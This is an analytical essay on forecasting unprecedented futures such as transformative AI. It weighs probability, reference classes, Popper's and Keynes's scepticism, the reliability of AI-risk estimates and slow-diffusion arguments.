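# Forecasting an Unfamiliar Future, and When to Take Unlikely Transformations Seriously

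## What an unfamiliar future is and what it means to forecast one

Forecasting means stating in advance what will happen, or how likely it is. Most forecasts concern events that have happened many times before, such as rain and elections, or quantities with decades of measurements. An unfamiliar future differs from the present in kind, so no past case closely resembles it. One example is a world in which machines do all scientific research. People disagree about whether anyone can forecast such a future, whether it is safe to assume it is unlikely until signs of it appear, and how much to prepare for something that may never happen.

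In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Holden Karnofsky compares the question of when the world's population will reach 10 billion with the question of when a technology that has never existed will change the world. Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, and the essay is part of a series he published in 2021. The technology he has in mind is transformative AI, by which he means "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He focuses in particular on AI that could automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology.

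Karnofsky gives three differences between forecasting transformative AI and more familiar kinds of forecasting. First, he is looking decades ahead, while weather forecasters look days ahead and election forecasters months. The longer horizon makes the task harder and leaves outsiders without a relevant track record to judge him by. Second, the election forecasters at FiveThirtyEight had hundreds of polls and a model of how well polls had predicted earlier elections. Nothing comparable exists for transformative AI, so the forecaster has to rely on judgment even in deciding which data matter. Third, no measure that people already watch moves steadily toward the outcome, as population does in a population forecast. Karnofsky thinks that extending a long-running trend is one of the better ways to forecast, but nobody publishes an index of the "weirdness of the world" that one could extend to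 a date.

He rejects the obvious candidate for such an index, which is how capable AI systems look. Computers were beating the best human chess players by 1997, long before any program could reliably tell dogs from cats in photographs, so the order in which machines acquire abilities is a poor guide to how far along they are. He also reports that AI researchers he knows disagree about whether the same result is huge or minor.

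### The population forecast, looked at more closely

The population question has turned out less simple than it looked in 2021. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects a rise from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. On the UN's figures, the world passes 10 billion at the beginning of the 2060s, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter on international institutions. It adds that in 1984 the UN projected the date of the 8-billionth birth to within a few months. Other demographers think the 10-billionth person may never be born. MoneyWeek's *How the dearth of babies will affect the global economy* reports a University of Washington forecast of a peak of 9.7 billion around 2064. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's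 *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), argue that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run. Their model puts the peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to RZN.info's *Axios* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios report.

These forecasters all see the same rising line but disagree about its underlying causes. A driver is a measurable cause of an outcome, and it can change in a regular way before the outcome shows any sign of changing. The standard example is water on a stove, which doesn't bubble at 150° Fahrenheit even though a thermometer shows it getting closer to boiling. The driver of population is fertility, which fell from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024, according to the United Nations. The replacement level is about 2.1. Even as fertility falls, the population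 keeps growing for decades because a large generation of young women is still reaching childbearing age, so the total alone shows no sign of a peak.

In 1960, the electrical engineers Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot forecast world population by extending the total alone. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) recounts that they fitted a curve to 24 estimates covering some two thousand years, and that the curve ran to infinity on November 13, 2026. It predicted well for a while, often better than the demographers did, but the real population began to fall behind it around 1993. For 2024, their equation gives more than 60 billion people. Time reported that von Foerster did not really believe the result. He was right not to, because a trend supports a forecast only while whatever produces the trend keeps working in the same way.

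### What a stated probability amounts to

Careful forecasters give probabilities instead of a yes or no. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. These figures make up a single forecast, which leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that transformative AI comes after 2100 or never. If it hasn't arrived by 2036, that won't make his forecast wrong, because he gave that outcome a probability of almost 90%.

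A forecaster who states probabilities can be tested over many forecasts for calibration, the match between those probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. Rain became more frequent as the stated chance rose, so the forecasts carried some information, but the forecaster was far too confident when giving high probabilities.

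Brier also proposed a score, which forecasters in many fields now use. For each possible outcome, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Add up the squares, then average over all the forecasts:

$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(f_{ij}-E_{ij})^2$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome $j$ on occasion $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 or 0. Suppose she gives rain 70% and no rain 30%, and it rains. Her score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Had it stayed dry, she would have scored 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, the price of being certain and wrong. (Many later writers count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every number.)

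In Brier's own example of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions and the forecaster scored 0.19, where lower is better. Giving rain a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42. Forecasting "no rain" with certainty every time would have scored 0.60, despite being right seven times. Exaggerated confidence makes the score worse overall. Brier designed it this way so that forecasters would have no reason to state anything but what they believed.

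The score is hard to use for forecasts of an unfamiliar future. Suppose one person gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and another gives it 1%. If it does not arrive, they score 0.02 and 0.0002, and both look very good. If it does arrive, they score 1.62 and 1.96, and both look very bad. The tenfold difference between their forecasts matters a great deal to anyone making plans, but the question will have only one outcome, which can hardly settle which forecast was better. The best available substitute is to check how the same people or methods have done on other questions, which is useful only if those questions are similar enough.

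### Choosing what to compare with

The person who said 30% every time was using a base rate, which is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. Brier advised forecasters with no skill at telling one day from another to state only the base rate. This is good advice, but it assumes that the forecaster knows which cases are comparable. She might count all days of the year, only days in January, or only January days with a falling barometer, and each of these reference classes gives a different base rate. For rain the problem is mild, because forecasters have long enough records to find out which class predicts best.

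Choosing a reference class is very hard for an event that has never happened. A forecaster could group transformative AI with technologies whose promoters said they would remake the world, most of which did not. A forecaster could also group it with changes in how humanity makes its living, such as farming and industry, which are very rare but have occurred, or with goals that a well-funded scientific field has pursued for decades. Each class is defensible, but they lead to very different probability estimates.

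A forecaster can estimate from the record of similar cases, which is called the outside view, or from the causes at work in the particular case, which is called the inside view. A couple renovating a kitchen take the inside view when they add up the weeks for plumbing, tiling and cupboards, and the outside view when they ask how long their neighbors' kitchens took. The outside view guards against wishful thinking about the details, but it requires a record of similar cases. The inside view can be used for something new, but a plausible story about causes can be wrong at any step, and the person telling it may not notice. Because an unfamiliar future has few close precedents, forecasters can make only limited use of the outside view, and much of the debate in this field is about how far to trust the inside view instead.

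Some economists would say that this is not a matter of probabilities at all. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind that one cannot. The throw of a die is a risk, and so is a fire insurer's exposure across ten thousand similar houses. Whether a new kind of business will succeed is closer to uncertainty, since nobody has similar cases to count. By this definition, Karnofsky's 10% is a number given under uncertainty. It expresses how confident a person is, like the odds at which she would bet, and two reasonable people may give different numbers without either having miscounted. Planners speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision do not know the probabilities or the right model, or cannot agree on them.

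### Questions that people run together

Karnofsky remarks that the differences he lists might lead some people to ignore transformative AI altogether, or to assume that it is very far away. Assuming it is far away is a belief about when it will happen, whereas ignoring it is a decision about what to do, and people can ignore things they think are quite likely.

Forecasting an unfamiliar future raises three separate questions: whether anyone can forecast an outcome, whether being impossible to forecast makes it unlikely or distant, and how much it should count in a decision made now. Nobody can forecast whether a stranger's phone number ends in an even digit, but that doesn't make an even digit unlikely. Inferring that an outcome is unlikely because nobody can forecast it requires a further premise, such as that most of the great transformations people imagine never happen. That premise may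 be true, but it needs its own evidence. A decision also depends on how much harm or good the outcome would do and whether acting early would make any difference.

A forecast of a single future can also be divided into whether it happens, when it happens and what life is like afterwards. There is fair agreement that the world's population will peak within this century. The United Nations gives this an 80% probability, up from around 30% a decade earlier. The forecasts above put the peak anywhere from the 2050s to the 2080s. Life after the peak is much harder to predict, so the familiar rise in population may lead to an unfamiliar future. As [Re]Group point out, the world's population last fell significantly during the Black Death in the fourteenth century. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick therefore have no modern case of a shrinking world against which to check the main economic consequences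 they set out, slow growth in particular.

With AI, the forecaster must first define the event being forecast. Karnofsky relies partly on a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The researchers gave a median date of about 2061 for when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some were instead asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their median was about 2138. It is hard to see how the two events could be nearly eighty years apart. Karnofsky concludes that the researchers were not thinking very hard about the questions, which seems fair. The gap also shows that a forecast date means little without the exact wording of the question.

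### How low is a low probability?

People use the phrase "low probability" for chances ranging from one in ten to one in a billion, a factor of a hundred million. One in ten is slightly less likely than getting three heads in a row from a fair coin, one in a thousand is about as likely as ten in a row, and one in a billion is about as likely as thirty.

Nobody needs an unusual theory of decision to take a one-in-ten chance of a serious outcome seriously. People buy insurance against much less likely events. Karnofsky's estimate for 2036 is about one in ten, so the dispute is over whether that number is right.

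For an event without precedent, the evidence usually can't distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. The probability also depends on the period. A steady chance of one in a thousand each year comes to about 9.5% over a century, so two people who agree on the yearly chance can seem to disagree enormously if one is talking about next year and the other about the next century.

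When someone estimates the probability of an event at one in a billion, the chance that their reasoning contains a mistake is far greater than the estimate itself. Such a small probability could matter much only if the stakes were enormous, and these are the cases where critics of expected value (the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability) are most persuasive. Their objections have little force when the estimate is one in ten. For the same reason, showing that a one-in-ten danger deserves attention doesn't establish anything about a one-in-a-billion danger.

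The literature contains three positions on unfamiliar futures. The first is that nobody can forecast them, and that the numbers people attach to them are guesses presented as measurements. The second is that we should presume they are unlikely, or at least far off, until strong evidence appears. The third, Karnofsky's, is that we can estimate them roughly from the factors that drive them, and that the lack of a visible trend is no reason to dismiss them.

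## The view that such futures cannot be forecast

People who hold that nobody can forecast an unfamiliar future usually accept probabilities for what Knight called risk, because those come from long records or from a well-understood mechanism. They argue that a probability for an event without precedent has neither basis, yet it looks the same on the page and readers give it the same authority. Some also argue that no amount of evidence would help, because the future depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this argument.

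### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the idea that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to foretell where humanity is going. He called this idea historicism, and Marxism was his main example. His preface condenses the case against it into five steps, quoted here in paraphrase from Vaden Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an attack on philosophers who plan for the very distant future:

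1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no science of history that predicts as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicists are aiming at something impossible.

Popper thought the claim about scientific knowledge was decisive. His short argument for it is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone worked out the next century's physics now, it would already be part of this century's physics. His longer proof, for which he credited a suggestion from Alan Turing, concerns a machine that tries to predict its own future results. Popper concluded that the machine could finish the calculation only when the results were already available.

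Popper's concern was also moral. In an interview that Masrani quotes, he described how Marxism had trapped him for a time as a young man. The reasoning was that socialism was scientifically certain to arrive, so anyone who resisted it was only prolonging the violence, and decent people had a duty to help it along. Masrani thinks people who expect superintelligent AI risk the same trap, since believing that a future is bound to come can make present suffering look unimportant.

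Knowledge shapes history, but some developments depend on new knowledge much less than others. The number of people who turn forty in 2060, for example, depends mostly on how many were born in 2020. Popper accepted this, writing that his argument rules out prediction only to the extent that growing knowledge may influence events, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. This concession doesn't help much with forecasting transformative AI, which would consist largely of new knowledge.

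The claim that nobody can predict future knowledge is weaker than it looks because, as Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues, it is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean whatever people will know later but don't know now, so nobody can have it now. The essay compares him to a professor who tells his class that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, it takes evidence to show that the future will contain important surprises. That evidence is good, as the essay grants, since the past was full of discoveries that nobody anticipated. But a generalization from the past allows exceptions, so it falls short of the proof Popper claimed to have.

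Mises Wire also mentions people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set. They predicted that a goal would be reached, but not the content of the discoveries needed to reach it. Popper's argument rules out only the second kind of prediction. Someone can likewise expect physicists to unify quantum mechanics with gravity one day without being able to write down a line of the theory.

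Having a clear goal doesn't make it easy to predict that the goal will be reached. Alchemists had a clear goal, but no chemical process turns lead into gold. The forecaster needs grounds for thinking that the goal is possible, that people will keep working toward it, and that their work can overcome the remaining obstacles. Human brains are some evidence that intelligent machines are possible, much as birds were for flying machines, but they are no guide to how long the work will take.

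The step from knowledge to history depends on what "predict" means. Popper was attacking what he called unconditional prophecies, which announce what must happen. Someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance by 2036 is not claiming that it must happen. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) argued that the critique goes too far. He discussed which forms of prediction remain possible and in what sense researchers can make falsifiable claims about the long-run future.

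Masrani defends Popper by separating laws from trends. A physical law holds everywhere and always, so astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 and that two moons of Uranus will collide in about a million years. A trend can stop at any time. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at age fifty. In Masrani's view, climate forecasts use laws, while forecasts of advanced AI only extend trends such as the growth of computing power. Max Daniel, the researcher he is answering, thinks the two kinds of forecast differ only in degree, because the climate of 2100 depends on future technology, economics and politics, all of which Popper's argument would make unpredictable.

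Daniel has the stronger argument. Climate scientists cope with unpredictable emissions by making conditional forecasts (if emissions follow this path, expect this much warming), which Popper allowed. People who forecast AI can do the same. Their forecasts are much less reliable, because physics ties emissions to warming and no comparable law ties computing power to what machines can do, but they are still possible. Popper also complained that historicists could not imagine their favorite trend ending, and this complaint applies equally to anyone who assumes that the next fifty years will resemble the last fifty.

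### Rare events and radical uncertainty

Several economists reached a similar conclusion without a logical proof. In a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*, John Maynard Keynes wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, that life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and that the weather is only moderately so. He contrasted these with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of wealthy people in the society of 1970. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about the latter and saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability.

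Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and that they do so by treating the present as a better guide to the future than experience justifies, trusting that current prices already reflect what is coming, and copying one another. He thought these habits flimsy and liable to collapse without warning. Although he believed that nobody could calculate the probabilities, he did not think this ignorance justified people's tendency to carry on as usual.

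People know much more about some of his examples than about others. A copper trader with a century of prices can be fairly confident of a wide range for the price in twenty years. Keynes had argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that people can sometimes tell which of two things is more likely without being able to put a number on either. "We simply do not know" is therefore best read as a denial that anyone can calculate the probabilities, which does not rule out rough comparisons.

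Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, focused on rare events in *The Black Swan* (2007). He describes a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for a thousand days. Each meal adds to the evidence that the farmer is a friend, so the turkey's confidence is highest just before the farmer kills it. The rarer an event is, the more data it takes to estimate its probability, and the less data there will be. A hundred years of records without a flood are hardly enough to tell whether a town floods once in 500 years or once in 5,000. Taleb advises paying attention to consequences, which are often easier to know than probabilities, and avoiding exposure to ruin. His scepticism about forecasting therefore makes him more cautious about unprecedented dangers.

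John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, brought these ideas together in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They distinguish puzzles, which enough information would solve, from mysteries, which people cannot define well enough for there to be an answer. One of their examples is President Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from 95% down to 40% or lower. Obama felt that the numbers disguised the uncertainty, and Kay and King think he was right to base his decision on the whole story instead. But the estimates surely mattered, because it is hard to believe he would have sent the helicopters if his advisers had put the chance at one in a thousand.

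In the same book, published just as Covid-19 was spreading, Kay and King told readers to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. They nonetheless thought it misleading to attach probabilities to pandemics, nuclear annihilation or robots subjugating humanity. They had foreseen the kind of event quite well, so someone who shares their view can still make useful forecasts in words.

For AI in particular, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that existing models of the future fail once greater-than-human intelligence arrives. Those models assume that people make the discoveries and decisions. After that point, something more intelligent would make them, and it might build something more intelligent still. A person would have to be equally intelligent to work out in detail what such an intelligence would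 do.

Some things beyond Vinge's horizon can still be forecast. A chess novice can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but she can predict that the grandmaster will beat her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this point in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Knowing what a capable agent is trying to achieve can support a forecast of the result without a forecast of the steps. This requires knowing the agent's aim. Vinge also thought the horizon itself could be roughly dated, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His argument concerns what life would be like after the change and leaves open whether and when the change will come.

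### Outcomes nobody has listed

To assign probabilities, a person needs a list of possible outcomes. If she is merely uncertain, the right outcome is on her list but she doesn't know which one it is. Philosophers call it unawareness when the right outcome is missing from the list because she has never thought of it. A European in 1490 planning for the year 1600 could not have assigned even a low probability to the effects of American silver on Spanish prices, because the idea would not have occurred to him.

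This troubles Bayesians, who hold that a rational person assigns probabilities to all the possibilities and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. On learning evidence $E$, her new probability for an outcome $A$ should be

$$P(A\mid E)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }E)}{P(E)}$$

The rule works only if she had already given $A$ a probability, so she can't use it when someone mentions an outcome she has never considered.

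The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a natural extension, which makes room for the new outcome and keeps the ratios among the old ones unchanged. Suppose a planner gives two outcomes 60% and 40%, and then hears of a third that she thinks deserves 20%. She scales the first two down to 48% and 32%, which keeps their ratio at three to two. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, whose *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) is about reasoning with unknown possibilities, deny that rationality always requires this. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You suspect an affair and think it much less likely that they are just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This new explanation makes the affair less likely relative to the friendship,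 so the ratio between the two old possibilities ought to change.

A cautious Bayesian may reserve some probability for "something I have not thought of". This helps her avoid overconfidence, but the probability is hard to revise or to use in decisions. To revise it after seeing a new AI system, for example, she would have to know how likely that system was to appear if an outcome she can't describe were coming. To use it in a decision, she would have to know how good or bad that outcome would be. She might look at how often similar surprises have happened in the past, but the choice of reference class for that base rate would be very doubtful.

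Someone can still give a probability that transformative AI arrives by 2036, because "it arrives" and "it does not arrive" cover every case, including the ones nobody has imagined. But their estimate depends on the routes and obstacles they know about, and they may have missed some of each, so they have reason to avoid extreme probabilities in either direction. Unawareness is a much more serious problem for anyone trying to describe the world afterwards, because there is no complete list of possibilities to start from.

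### Are probabilities of AI catastrophe good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They largely agree that a unique event can in principle be given a probability, but they argue that current estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are so poorly supported that governments should not act on them. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a forecaster's number is not a reason unless the forecaster can explain it. They consider inductive, deductive and subjective estimates and find none good enough.

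An inductive estimate comes from counting similar past cases, known as a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect reference class and that some events simply have better ones than others. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers the insurer counts, which is good enough to set a premium. It was harder to forecast whether Greece would leave the euro, but a forecaster could still compare it with failed negotiations or with countries leaving treaties. For extinction by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main questions, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Their argument against precise numbers is persuasive. But because they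 accept that reference classes differ only in degree, it supports giving a very wide range better than it supports giving no estimate.

A deductive estimate comes from a model of how the event would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor give the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact as an example that works. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that a probability estimate can be well founded even when the event has no human precedent. They think the method works here only because asteroids are a purely physical system. The nearest equivalent for AI starts by assuming that a machine would need about as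 much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier, and it doesn't help settle whether people would lose control.

That leaves subjective estimates, which express the forecaster's own judgment. The best evidence on these comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. The figures below, which Narayanan and Kapoor report, are estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100.

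| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Skilled forecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, with hardly any quantitative models. The estimates vary so widely that many must be badly wrong, but this doesn't show that the low ones are right. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the skilled forecasters over the AI experts, but they suspect that both groups' estimates are too high.

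Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters cannot earn trust through their records on other questions. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. The first should score better on average, but their forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. If the minimum is $\varepsilon$, the average gap in their Brier scores is of the order of $\varepsilon^3$, and the number of forecasts needed to detect it grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$. For a minimum of 1%, that is about a trillion forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can tell from a track record whether a forecaster overestimates rare dangers.

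This is too strong. The calculation gives the two forecasters different questions and mixes rare events with ordinary ones, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the difference between the forecasters. Checking the rare events separately is far easier. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, whereas if 1% were right, at least one would happen about 95% of the time. A few hundred questions would therefore be enough to show that her estimates are too high. The main difficulty is that nobody has that many questions that resemble human extinction.

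Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why estimates may be too high. They argue that people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out reasons why estimates may be too low because, they say, whoever wants to restrict AI development has to justify the numbers. Yet they also write that such restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader objected in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would increase it. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk does need a separate argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor promised for a later essay.

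Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, dismissed the essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian ideas. That seems unfair, because the essay accepts probabilities for unique events and objects to the evidence behind these particular ones. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* goes further and questions whether any outcome could show such an estimate to be wrong. Someone who gives extinction a 30% chance can say afterwards that she thought it unlikely if it doesn't happen, or that she warned of it if it does.

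The same is true of a single rain forecast, as Cosmos Institute in effect concedes by accepting numbers from forecasters who answer hundreds of similar questions. The complaint therefore rests on the lack of comparable cases. Following the philosopher Alan Hájek, the essay argues that even a purely personal probability requires deciding what kind of event is being forecast. This applies to rain too, but the decision matters much only when different reference classes give very different estimates, as they do for AI.

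Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND on when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Language models largely drafted the report under the researchers' direction. The researchers agree with the sceptics that no forecast of that event has yet come due, so forecasters have no record to judge. They also cite a review of 95 earlier predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. But they rate growth in computing power, levels of investment and the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates as fairly robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI's performance on well-defined tasks and its effects on the economy, where forecasters can build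 up a record.

### Does "carry on as normal" follow?

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen published a blog essay that The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He wrote that nearly all Americans alive today have lived in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no truly radical technological change. He expected AI to end that period. He argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw where the printing press would lead. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many, and thought a long chain of arguments for it should not impress anyone very much. He concluded that societies should go ahead with AI.

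The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered within days, in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy, as he describes it, is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a vast alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what was going to happen. Alexander argues that someone who knew nothing about whether a statement was true would have to give it a 50% probability, so anyone who gives the danger a much lower probability must know something and should say what it is.

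Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make a danger unlikely. His 50% is harder to defend, because it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Giving each possibility an equal chance yields 50% if the list is "AI kills everyone or it doesn't", but 25% if the list is "AI kills everyone, impoverishes everyone, enriches everyone or changes little". Someone who knows nothing about the outcome has no reason to prefer either list.

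The charge of fallacy doesn't apply to another of Cowen's arguments. He imagined someone asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and he answered that staying on the ground is not an option, because the stable period is ending whatever anyone does. If that is true, the choice is between two uncertain futures, and caution doesn't obviously favor either. But the claim that slowing down would fail, or would do more harm than good, is itself a forecast about radical technological change, which Cowen had said nobody predicts well. By May 2023 he was emphasizing the burden of proof, arguing in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the people who worry need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

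More generally, defenders of probability argue that people who refuse to give a number still imply one by the choices they make. Suppose a government declines to spend $1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a $1 trillion loss if the danger were real. If money is all that counts, declining makes sense only if the chance of the loss is below one in a thousand. The government has made a judgment about the probability even if nobody wrote it down, and it would do better to state that judgment so that others could criticize it.

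Sceptics can answer that the refusal implies only an upper limit on the probability, not a specific value. They can also point to choices that no single probability can explain. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if they thought there were fewer than 30 black balls. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if they thought there were more than 30. Strict Bayesians call this a mistake. Others consider it a reasonable preference for known odds, and say it shows that people can choose deliberately without having a single probability in mind.

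Institutions often prepare for events without agreeing on how likely they are. Cosmos Institute observes that governments prepare for pandemics this way, funding several approaches at once and favoring steps that are cheap and easy to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

So people can act without a probability, but to set priorities they need some view of which events are more likely than others. Narayanan and Kapoor remark at the start of their essay that governments don't worry much about alien invasion. No government has a base rate for alien invasions or a model of how one would happen, but it would be odd to conclude that defending against them deserves as much money as preparing for a pandemic.

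## The view that they should be presumed unlikely or far off

Some people accept that forecasters can give transformative AI a probability, but think the probability should start low and stay low until someone produces strong evidence. Most people who worry less about an alien invasion than about a pandemic reason in the same way. Pandemics have happened many times, alien invasions never have, and things that have never happened usually don't happen in the next year.

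In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky treats this as a question about the burden of proof. He says that such forecasts at first struck him, too, as too wild to be likely, and he thinks people who react this way usually have a simple comparison in mind. When a founder says her startup will be the next Google, a listener may find no flaw in her plan and still doubt her, because almost no startups become anything like Google. The comparison supplies what Bayesians call a prior, the probability to start from before looking at the details of the case. The founder can try to raise that probability by explaining how her company differs from the others. Karnofsky accepts this way of arguing, but he thinks most of the comparisons people use for transformative AI give too low a prior.

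### Slow growth and slow adoption

World output has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, a period that includes the railway, electric power and the computer. Karnofsky thinks AI that automated scientific research might raise growth to 100% a year or more. The economy would then double at least every year, rather than about every 23 years as it does at 3% growth. The world economy has never made such a jump, and growth in the richest countries has been slowing. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable ground for doubt, and it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

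Economists have also found reasons to expect growth to stay slow. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about AI's future, cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep making discoveries at the same pace. Other economists think that an industry where innovation is slow holds back every industry that depends on it. AI could then speed up many kinds of work, but the parts of the economy it can't speed up would still limit growth.

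Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the fullest account of why powerful technologies take effect slowly. It separates four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use through society, which may require firms to reorganize and laws and customs to change. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limits, and that better AI does little to remove the limits on the later stages.

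In a talk with the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan compared AI with the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. He said that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In riskier work, progress has been slower still. Prospect magazine reports that AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis have often failed when hospitals tried them, and that self-driving cars took far longer than expected because drivers meet so many unusual situations.

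Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn against confusing the deployment of a product, which only makes it available, with its diffusion into use. About 11% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and about 12% did in 2024. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day, but that figure rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This rise fits the claim that products matter as much as capabilities, but it also means that some barriers to adoption can fall very quickly.

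By May 2026 the economy still looked ordinary. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This is what they would expect, but it is weaker as evidence against a fast transformation, since growth would also look average in the early years of one.

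The slow-diffusion argument supports theview that transformation is far off much better than the view that it is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which did transform the world, and they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. They thought the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. In their view, someone at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers.

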